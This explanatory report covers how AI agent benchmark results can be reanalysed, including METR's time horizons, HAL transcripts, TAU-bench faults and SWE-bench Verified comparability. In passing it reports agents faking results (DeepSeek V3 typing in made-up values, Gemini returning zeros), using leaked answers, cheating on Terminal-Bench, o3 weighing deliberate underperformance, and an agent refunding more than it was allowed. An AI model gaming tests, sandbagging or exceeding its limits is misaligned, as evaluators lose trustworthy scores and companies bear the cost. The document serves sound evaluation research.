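METR's file also shows how often repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome, which the curve leaves out. Runs of the same task share its difficulty, so if difficulty varies greatly between tasks, those runs will tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen and Fithian noticed that METR's runs have matching outcomes more often than independent runs would. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends a simple test for such hidden differences, which compares how often repeated runs all succeed with how often the single-run success rate predicts they would.

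Zhao uses this agreement to measure whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. With a constant hazard, an agent that has to succeed twice on a 10-minute task faces the same risk as one that has to succeed once on a 20-minute task. In the example above, the agent succeeds twice on 25 per cent of the harder 10-minute tasks and 87 per cent of the easier ones, or 56 per cent overall. It also succeeds on 56 per cent of 20-minute tasks in a single run.

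If the hazard rises during a task, the later minutes are the riskiest, and a task less than twice as long already carries double the risk. If the hazard falls, the task has to be more than twice as long. Let S(t) be the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length t. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is then

S(2^(1/k) × t)

The multiplier is 2 for k = 1, about 1.4 for k = 2 and 4 for k = 0.5. An analyst can measure both success rates, read off the multiplier and calculate k. The next table shows this calculation for tasks at a model's 50 per cent horizon when METR's curve has a slope of 0.8.

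| Hazard within each task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rises (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

A rising hazard within tasks goes with more agreement between runs. On its own, it would make the overall curve steep, so if the observed curve is shallow, the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. Runs of the same task will then usually end the same way.

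### What Zhao found in METR's two releases

Zhao applied the method to Time Horizon 1.0, with 170 tasks, and to version 1.1, with 228. The two releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent test of the first. None of the more than 600 combinations of model and method gave significant evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. Zhao describes this as a failure to find a falling hazard, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one.

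For the leading models (those with horizons of at least 100 minutes), the results often suggest a rising hazard. The table shows how many of these models had a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard.

| Runs and tasks used | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs launched at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
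| Only tasks that engineers completed under timed conditions | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no result | 0 of 6 |

For GPT-5 in version 1.1, two successes on a task were about as likely as one success on a task 1.4 times as long. Merlet Echavarría, whom Zhao cites, separately analysed METR's runs and found that the 50 per cent horizon for four successes in a row was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single success, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

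The last two rows of the table weaken the finding for version 1.1. Smaller samples give wider intervals, which may explain some of the weakening, but the estimates also moved closer to a constant hazard. The median of 1/k, which is 1 for a constant hazard and lower for a rising one, was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones. Each group alone gives a weaker effect than the two together, so mixing them may have produced some of the apparent rise in hazard. The comparison is loose because the three medians cover different sets of models, and Zhao has not identified the cause.

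To read these results as evidence of a rising hazard, one has to accept six assumptions:

1. Runs of the same task are independent of each other once the task is given. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, they will agree for the wrong reason, and the hazard will seem to rise. Comparing runs launched at different times helps only with faults that affect a single batch.
2. Tasks of the same length differ by a multiplier on the hazard, and the spread of these multipliers is the same for short and long tasks.
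3. The success rate of single runs follows METR's curve. The rise or fall within a task does not have to follow any particular formula.
4. METR's scheduling, its choice of which tasks to repeat and its marking of crashed runs had nothing to do with the results. A task's chance of having enough runs to count may depend on its length and on its difficulty, but only separately. If METR tended to repeat tasks that were both long and hard, the estimate could be wrong.
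5. Changes in the mix of task types, from short tasks to long ones, do not distort the comparison.
6. A task that takes a person t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one.

Zhao could partly check some of these. METR's records include start times for many runs. Runs launched together agreed no more often than runs launched apart, but the test would probably have missed a modest effect. Random errors in the human times are less of a worry, because they would generally make a rising hazard harder to detect.

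METR's data cannot test the sixth assumption, because each task has only one length. An agent that fails most eight-hour tasks may have made its mistakes in the seventh hour, or the tasks may have been beyond it from the first minute. Without this assumption, k above 1 means only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. That explanation is quite plausible, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes and then climbs steeply.

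### The experiment that would answer it

Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs. They could divide an eight-hour task into stages that end after one, two, four and eight hours of human work, run the same agent on it many times and record the stage at which each run first fails. They could also start runs from the halfway point, some with a correct history and others with a planted mistake. This would show whether the agent's own errors cause further errors and how often it recovers.

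Detailed logs of ordinary runs can't show whether one error caused the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the agent, or the file may have been hard to edit. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to plant the errors.

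Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured accuracy turn by turn on a very simple task. The model receives a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it adds the number for a new word to a running total. They scored each addition separately, so an old mistake did not count again. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. When they altered the history so that more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, even for very large models.

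The hazard does rise on this task, partly because of the model's own errors. But errors no longer had this effect in versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect is therefore a doubtful explanation for Zhao's results on leading models, most of which also reason. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found a related effect in another long, easy task, where the model's count, once wrong, stayed wrong until the researchers stated the correct value.

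*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on artificial tasks of fixed lengths. A constant hazard best fit the relationship between success and task length in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. Within long runs, however, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, a discrepancy one would broadly expect from Zhao's argument. The fall may partly reflect earlier errors carried forward, since the agents rarely recovered from a mistake.

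Other researchers have built further parts of the experiment. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthen a task by inserting steps that even a perfect agent could not skip. In *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), every run continues to step 150 even if the model makes a mistake, so one run gives the result for every length from 1 to 150. That study had only 15 tasks of each kind, and it removed the randomness from the models' answers, so repeating a run would add little information.

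The closest test so far is probably one by the software company Postman. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) built workflows of up to 20 subtasks, cut each one off at every length, and ran 19 models five times on each version. The models passed 93 per cent of single subtasks. If failures were independent, they would have passed 41 per cent of the 20-subtask workflows, but they passed 74 per cent, leaving out two workflows with long versions that no model could pass.

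That looks like a falling hazard, but Wan and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is that a model that can handle the early parts of a workflow can usually handle the later parts. The other is that grading differs with length. A long workflow is graded only on its final subtask and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, so an agent can skip some of the work and still pass. If the graders checked every subtask at every length, the existing design could show where runs first fail, at least for artificial office software.

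## Agent transcripts read again to see how the score was earned

The re-analyses of METR's runs relied mainly on whether each run passed. A pass can leave out a lot about what the agent did. In Postman's workflows, for example, an agent could skip some of the work and still succeed. A transcript contains the agent's messages, the commands it ran and their results, so a reader can often work out how the agent earned its score.

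A Princeton University team (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) published a large collection of agent transcripts with its *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). The paper describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The team wanted to compare accuracy and cost across models and scaffolds under one harness, and to study how the agents behaved. The runs cost about $40,000, so the team could afford only one round of most tests.

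### What the transcripts contained

The logs hold 2.5 billion tokens, too many for people to read, so Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, to have GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks and answer questions about each one. The questions covered whether the agent broke an instruction, misused a tool, recovered from a mistake, checked its answer, met an obstacle in the test environment, or cheated.

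In eight runs on AssistantBench, which tests web research, the agent came across the benchmark's answers in a public dataset or a research paper. One question asked for the closest eatery to a state park in Connecticut that was still open at 11 pm on Wednesdays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the question online with the answer "McDonald's", noted that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems, and then searched for the restaurant's opening hours to confirm it. In another run, GPT-4.1 found an answer but decided not to use it. The eight runs therefore can't all be counted as passes gained from leaked answers, and only the transcripts show which ones were.

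Other agents faked their results. On CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce published research, DeepSeek V3 edited a paper's code after it failed and typed in made-up values, while o4-mini guessed from what it already knew about the methods. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to calculate a grid of numbers but returned all zeros. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that the ability to write and run code gives agents many unintended ways to solve a task. Kapoor and colleagues give examples of these shortcuts but don't report how often they occurred, so anyone reusing the scores can't tell how much the shortcuts raised them.

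Faults in the test setup had the opposite effect. Browsers crashed, files were missing and software failed to install. The table gives the share of runs in which GPT-5 found such an obstacle.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 40% | 11% |

It doesn't follow that the test caused 40 per cent or more of the failures, because agents can get past some obstacles, and an agent that fails after meeting one might have failed anyway. On SciCode, more than a quarter of the successful runs also met an obstacle. Agents completed fewer than a tenth of the SciCode tasks, so Kapoor and colleagues counted a run as successful if it passed any part of a task. For AssistantBench, GPT-5 was told to flag a run only if it had ended without a final answer, and such a run could hardly have succeeded.

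Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether an obstacle caused a failure. To find out, they would have to save the state of the run at that point, remove the obstacle and let the agent continue, which they could not afford. The same caution applies to their finding that agents which checked their work were 13 to 87 per cent more likely to succeed, because stronger models may simply check more often.

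The most serious fault was in the airline part of TAU-bench, where agents handle requests from simulated customers. Kapoor and colleagues used a scaffold from the benchmark's official code that first shows the model some worked examples. After they spent about $1,000 on these runs, the log analysis showed that the examples included items from the test, so they threw out all the scores.

Although the leak made the accuracy figures meaningless, the transcripts still contain real examples of mistakes that would cost a company or its customers money. In one, an agent refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100. In another, it charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000. Pass-or-fail scoring counts these mistakes the same as any other failure, including a polite refusal to act.

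### How reliable is an automated reader?

Kapoor and colleagues had human reviewers check samples of the runs that GPT-5 flagged. The reviewers agreed with 87 per cent of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench and 94 per cent of 36 on TAU-bench. On CORE-Bench, they agreed with all 31 flags for agents checking their own work. The samples are small, so even full agreement on 31 flags is compatible with an error rate of about 9 per cent.

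These figures also don't measure what GPT-5 missed, because the checkers looked only at flagged runs. They leave out cheating and obstacles, the two categories someone reusing the data would most want to correct for. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, largely agreed with GPT-5 on one of the questions (0.82 after correction for chance), but both models could have missed the same things.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later measured the misses in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, using the same 50 airline tasks with a different scaffold and 13 models. They asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read failed runs and judge whether the agent or the task was at fault, then checked every task by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that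 the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading.

A team at Amazon had already checked the same tasks, but Kirgis and colleagues discovered this only after finishing their analysis. The table compares the other three readers with their manual check.

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks found (of 25) | Sound tasks flagged (of 25) | Overall agreement |
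|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 72% |

Since the manual check flagged exactly half the tasks, a reader who flagged tasks at random would agree with it about 50 per cent of the time. Both models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Dropping every task that GPT-5 flagged would leave 15, two of them faulty. The models' figures may also be slightly inflated, because Kirgis and colleagues did their manual check after seeing the automated results. The two human teams disagreed about nine tasks, so the manual check is itself an imperfect standard.

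Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the models' average score from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, where the score is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts. These averages imply that the models scored under 2 per cent on the faulty tasks. Broken tasks should produce low scores, but the figure also reflects how Kirgis and colleagues searched. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and they told the automated readers to ignore runs that had passed. They would therefore have missed any fault that let bad work pass, so their correction could only raise the scores.

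Analysts of transcripts can also choose their categories after seeing the data, just as users of the claimant count could choose a convenient starting date. Kapoor and colleagues chose their six topics in advance but repeatedly reworded the questions as the answers came in. Kirgis and colleagues recommend settling the wording on one set of transcripts and testing it against human readers on another. They also advise comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs before drawing conclusions about the score. If agents cheat almost only in runs that fail anyway, cheating barely inflates the result. Their advice is sensible, although some of them work for organisations that make log-reading tools, including Transluce, and so have an interest in the practice.

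A second reading can also support the original score. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of two of its own models, found that agents could cheat on all four agent benchmarks it used by looking up the solution online or in a project's stored history. The developer removed the stored histories, checked every run with an automated judge, added a manual review and found no significant cheating. This somewhat supports those scores, although the developer was checking its own work and the judge checked only for those known ways of cheating.

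### Fixes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

An agent can also pass without cheating and still produce code that a real project would reject. SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. In real projects, maintainers read each proposed change (a "pull request", or PR) and decide whether to merge it into the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested how often the two standards agree. METR took the fixes from runs that Epoch AI had stored, so the study itself reuses someone else's evaluation results.

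Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. The fixes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 bugs and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each fix, though they may have recognised some.

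The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of the human fixes, even though all of them had originally been merged. METR treated this as a measure of how inconsistent or strict reviewers are, and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 per cent of the bugs but produced an acceptable fix for only about 23 per cent. The maintainers would thus accept roughly four in ten of the AI fixes that pass, compared with 68 per cent of the human ones. METR itself reports that about half of the passing fixes would not be merged, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewers.

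METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68 per cent figure. With 47 fixes, its standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55 to 81 per cent. The adjusted gap would then be between 16 and 30 points, which is still large at the lower end.

Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which may not matter to someone who needs a quick private repair. They rejected others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem, which matters to everyone. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request check one particular change and may reject other valid solutions. METR also checked for this and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 bugs, although it did not choose the bugs at random.

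A score of 60 per cent therefore does not mean that the model produces usable fixes for 60 per cent of bugs. But METR does not present the gap between the score and the share of usable fixes as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a rejected fix. Better instructions might also solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind today's best models.

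A reuser also cannot correct the scores by applying a fixed discount. METR converted both the automatic test results and the maintainers' decisions into time horizons. Based on the automatic tests, the horizon was 39 minutes for GPT-5, 35 for Claude Opus 4 and 31 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Based on the maintainers' decisions, the horizons were 2, 4 and 6 minutes respectively. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the choice of standard can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

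Some newer benchmarks build the maintainers' standard into the test. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and defined what they would merge. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that even the most capable models struggle with FrontierCode.

### What a transcript leaves out

Models often state their intentions only in the reasoning they write before they act, and developers of commercial models often leave this reasoning out of transcripts or release only a summary. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly, so its final answers were the same as those of a model that had never considered it. Without the full reasoning, an outsider can see that an agent opened a page with the answers, but not whether it went looking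 for them.

Some facts are missing from the log. Kapoor and colleagues found that the hosting company Together AI began serving a new version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the new version was released. Runs from before and after that day would appear to come from the same model.

Evaluators also have reasons to withhold logs, since a published transcript can leak questions and answers into training data. HAL encrypts its transcripts and publishes the program that decrypts them, which should stop automated collection but not a determined person. Developers also worry about privacy and trade secrets, so Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details or giving access only to independent evaluators. The shared format that Batzner and colleagues propose can optionally include an agent's full record of tool use.

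Releasing only some transcripts can bias what later analysts find. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, began to require transcripts after people found cheating on its leaderboard, but its *Leaderboard integrity update* requires them only for runs that passed. Outsiders can use these to find passes that an agent didn't earn, but not failures caused by faults in the test.

### When a reuser can repair the score

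A score is easiest to correct when the log contains the agent's final answer and only the grading was wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code scaffold scored 77.8 per cent on CORE-Bench under an automatic grader that, according to Kirgis and colleagues, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website now also lists a manual score of 95.5 per cent for the same agent. The Princeton team has since declared the benchmark solved and has stopped adding new models to the leaderboard so that it can study how reliably agents perform.

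A correction to the grading has to cover every agent in a comparison. The next agent on the CORE-Bench list, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has only an automatic score, which is 62.2 per cent. Comparing that with Opus 4.5's manually graded 95.5 per cent would overstate Opus 4.5's lead, because part of the gap comes from more generous grading.

If the tasks are faulty, a reuser can drop them, but the remaining score is less precise. With 25 airline tasks left, a model that scores 40 per cent has a standard error of about 10 points. The alternative is to fix the tasks and run the agents again. Terminal-Bench (2026) did this in May 2026 after finding problems in 28 of its 89 tasks, and most of the agents it re-tested improved. The new scores could not have come from the old logs, because no agent had yet attempted the corrected tasks.

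When runs involve cheating or crashes, an analyst can often estimate only a range from the log, not a corrected score. Terminal-Bench gives zero to any run in which the agent took the solution from the internet. That rule is fair for a contest, but the resulting score is a minimum estimate of ability, since the agent might have solved the task without help. Crashes also leave a range. If an agent passes 50 of 100 runs and a fault in the test cuts short 20 of the others, it would have passed between 50 and 70 without the fault. Leaving out the 20 runs gives 62.5 per cent, which is a good estimate only if the fault affected easy and hard tasks equally often.

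No such range is available for the TAU-bench runs with leaked examples, because the leak could have affected every run. The logs were enough to prove the scores wrong, but finding out what the agents would have scored would require new runs with clean examples.

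## Coding scores compared across system cards

A system card usually gives a score without the transcripts behind it, so anyone comparing two companies' cards has to judge whether the scores are comparable from a few lines of methodology, often in a footnote. SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that METR's maintainers examined, is a good case to study because the leading developers routinely reported a score on it with each new model from 2024 to early 2026.

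### How an item is scored

Each item starts from a bug report or change request that one of 12 open-source Python projects has already resolved with a pull request. The model gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the harness then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second already passes on the old code and is run again to check that the change has not broken anything else. The model gets the point only if every test passes.

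The projects' programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so the benchmark reuses data produced for another purpose. In the original SWE-bench, this often made the grading unfair. One task required the new code to give a warning in exact words that appeared nowhere in the bug report. OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent on the new set, compared with 16 per cent on the original. OpenAI also warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, since the projects' code was public.

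### Setups that changed from release to release

Developers did not always run all 500 tasks. OpenAI left out 23 that would not run on its infrastructure, and Anthropic left out 11 when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also used different tools, reasoning settings and numbers of trials (a trial is one attempt at the whole set). The table lists the main setups in order of release.

| Model | Tasks | Other features of the setup |
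|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | Average of 4 trials |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command-line, file-editing and planning tools |
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | OpenAI's own prompts and tools |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 500 | No planning tool, extended reasoning off |
| GPT-5 at launch | 477 | |
| GPT-5 from September 2025 | 500 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | Two tools, extra instructions in the prompt, average of 10 trials |
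| Gemini 3 Pro | 500, apparently | Command-line, file and submit tools, average of 10 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Extended reasoning off, average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on at maximum effort, average of 25 trials |

Developers disclosed many of these changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* mentions the missing planning tool and notes that OpenAI's scores cover only 477 tasks. It also states that Anthropic reports whichever score is higher, with or without extended reasoning. Picking the better of two settings inflates a score slightly, for the same reason that picking the better of two model versions does.

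The notes can also go out of date. When OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, it said it had fixed its infrastructure and now reported on all 500 tasks. A researcher reusing the scores who knows only about the 477-task subset would probably adjust GPT-5.2's score for a problem that no longer affected it.

### What 23 missing tasks can do to a score

Suppose a model passes 80 per cent of 477 tasks, which is 381.6 tasks on average over several trials. If it would have failed all 23 of the others, its score on the full set is 381.6 / 500, or 76.3 per cent. If it would have passed all 23, its score is 404.6 / 500, or 80.9 per cent. For any score p on the 477 tasks, in per cent, the score on all 500 must lie between

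0.954p and 0.954p + 4.6

The range is 2.2 points wide with Anthropic's 489 tasks. Epoch AI's own tests leave out 16 tasks, according to its SWE-bench Verified page, so their range is 3.2 points wide.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives the lower limit for GPT-4.1 as 52.1 per cent, compared with its reported score of 54.6. The upper limit would be 56.7. GPT-5's scores allow a rough check of the method. At launch it scored 74.9 per cent on 477 tasks, which implies between 71.5 and 76.1 on the full set. A month later, Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* reported its score as 72.8, which is inside that range. If nothing else had changed, GPT-5 passed about 7 of the 23 restored tasks, a much lower share than it passed of the other 477. The omitted tasks may be harder than average, although chance differences between runs could also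 explain the two-point drop.

A range this wide often leaves it unclear which of two models is better. A model with 80 per cent on 477 tasks could be ahead of or behind one with 79 per cent on all 500. The overall scores alone can't narrow the range, but OpenAI also published the names of the 23 tasks it left out for GPT-4.1. Anyone with the second model's result on each task can therefore remove the same 23 and compare the two scores directly. Stanford's AIMS lab has released per-task results for 134 systems.

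The number of trials matters less than it might seem, because averaging over more trials makes a score steadier without raising or lowering it on average. For a score of 80 per cent on 500 tasks, the standard error from run-to-run variation is at most 1.8 percentage points for one trial, 0.8 for five, 0.6 for ten and 0.4 for 25. In practice it is smaller, because a model passes some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

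### One row of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card

The summary table in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card lists five scores for SWE-bench Verified: 80.8 per cent for Opus 4.6, 80.9 for Opus 4.5, 77.2 for Sonnet 4.5, 76.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 80.0 for GPT-5.2. One critic, who had worked on the benchmark at OpenAI, concluded that only the Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scores are comparable with each other.

The setups for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differed. Anthropic averaged Sonnet 4.5's score over ten trials and added a prompt telling the model to use its tools heavily, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first. Opus 4.5's score came from five trials, and its system card mentions no such prompt. If any difference in setup rules out a comparison, no two scores in the row can be compared.

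That standard is too strict for the three Claude scores, because Anthropic measured how much some of the differences in setup affect the scores. Opus 4.5 scored 80.6 per cent with reasoning on, 0.3 points below its published score. Opus 4.6 scored 81.4 per cent with a longer version of the Sonnet 4.5 prompt, about half a point more than without it. These effects could be larger for other models, but they are small next to the 3.7-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so it is reasonable to conclude that Opus 4.5 did better on these tasks. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 is less than a tenth of a point, too small to show that either model did better.

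The critic's objection is stronger for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Google and OpenAI used their own prompts and tools, and the card doesn't show how their models would have scored with Anthropic's.

Small choices like these affect other people's charts. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) plots nine of Anthropic's scores over time. For the last step, it uses the Opus 4.6 score with the changed prompt, so the chart shows a gain of 0.52 points over Opus 4.5. With the score from Anthropic's own summary table, it would show a very small fall. Keenable notes the prompt change and the 25 trials, so a careful reader can spot the problem.

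### Differences that a reuser can't bound

An omitted task can change the number of passes by at most one, but a different scaffold can change the result on every task, so we can't calculate a useful limit on its effect. Epoch AI found that the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points, and the effect could be larger in other cases. In 2024 OpenAI cited a wider spread on an easier version of the benchmark, where GPT-4 scored 2.7 per cent with an early scaffold and 28.3 per cent with a later one. The programming interface that connects the tester's software to the model can also matter. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface.

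Some published scores are also based on several attempts. For its "high compute" results, Anthropic had the model produce several fixes in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest. This raised Sonnet 4's score from 72.7 to 80.2 per cent and Sonnet 4.5's from 77.2 to 82.0. Mixing the two kinds of score could put Sonnet 4, from May 2025, within a point of Opus 4.5, released six months later. Outsiders can't convert one into the other, because the gain differs between models and the scoring model is private.

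Hardware is easy to overlook. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic found that tight memory limits made results vary by up to 13 per cent. It doubled the limits for tasks that ran into them, and errors of this kind fell below 1 per cent. A reader of another company's card usually cannot tell whether memory limits affected its results.

### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

Even with perfectly matched setups, these scores would not have been a valid measure of frontier coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting them, and it advised other developers to do the same.

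OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. They judged 59.4 per cent of the tasks to be seriously faulty:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task's tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the model had no way of knowing it had to use.
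- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not mention. One pull request had fixed three separate problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the full 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that let bad fixes through, the fault that METR's maintainers found. Still, 16.4 per cent is high for a set in which three people had already checked each item, and whose error rate Epoch AI had earlier described as relatively low.

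OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized details of every task, with up to 15 turns to elicit them. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's ID number alone.

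GPT-5 had been given the correct answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaked answers and then read the published examples itself. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how many tasks the models had seen or how many extra points each model gained. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it gives no figure that someone reusing the scores could subtract. Anthropic argued in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that memorised solutions do not explain that model's improvement.

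### What this does to trends built on the old scores

Faulty tests make progress look slower than it is, while leaked answers that models have memorised make it look faster. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, and a model at 80.9 would already have passed 97 per cent of the passable tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. An analyst could mistake that for a slowdown in AI progress when models were running out of tasks they could pass.

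Scores later rose above 83.6 per cent. Morph (2026), a software vendor, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0 per cent, which is 25 failures on 500 tasks. If the tests had not changed, the model passed at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. It may have memorised the fixes or guessed the hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code. The reviewers described the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and they may also have underestimated what a very good programmer could work out. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

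The series still has some use. The rise from GPT-4o's 33.2 per cent in 2024 to GPT-5's 74.9 a year later is larger than any known effect of changing the setup on this benchmark, although leaked answers could account for an unknown part of it. The order of models may also hold. In Morph's figures, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 rank in the same order on SWE-bench Verified as on SWE-bench Pro, the harder test that OpenAI recommended as a replacement and found less contaminated. However, three models from one company are weak evidence, and a trend that depends on gains of a few points among the highest scores has little value.

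Comparisons between companies are also harder after February 2026, because OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores while Anthropic continued for some models. Morph found no published score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A chart of the best score per month will therefore increasingly reflect which companies still report the benchmark. Anyone who uses these scores in a capability index should check how much the results change without them.

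### Fixed tools or each company's own

Developers can reasonably argue for using different setups, because they train models to work with particular tools and a model may do worse with unfamiliar ones. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex specifically to work in Codex, its own coding tool. If a tester gives every model the same basic tools, a model's score may understate how well it would perform for a customer.

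OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of comparison. In a controlled comparison, the tester keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same and uses either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance, so a difference in scores can reasonably count as a difference between models. In a whole-system comparison, the tester uses the setup that suits each model best, and the result applies to the model and its tools together. OpenAI asks testers to say which kind they are reporting.

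The Opus 4.6 system card shows how much the harness matters. Anthropic ran GPT-5.2-Codex twice on Terminal-Bench 2.0, once with the harness it used for Opus 4.6 and once with OpenAI's own.

| Model and harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, shared harness | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, shared harness | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's harness | 64.7% |

Opus 4.6 leads OpenAI's model by 7.9 points in the controlled comparison, but by only 0.7 when OpenAI's model uses its developer's own harness. Anthropic's summary table gives the higher OpenAI score, so that row compares Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose harness with OpenAI's model in its developer's harness. Someone who copies only that row won't know about this difference unless they also read a figure caption.

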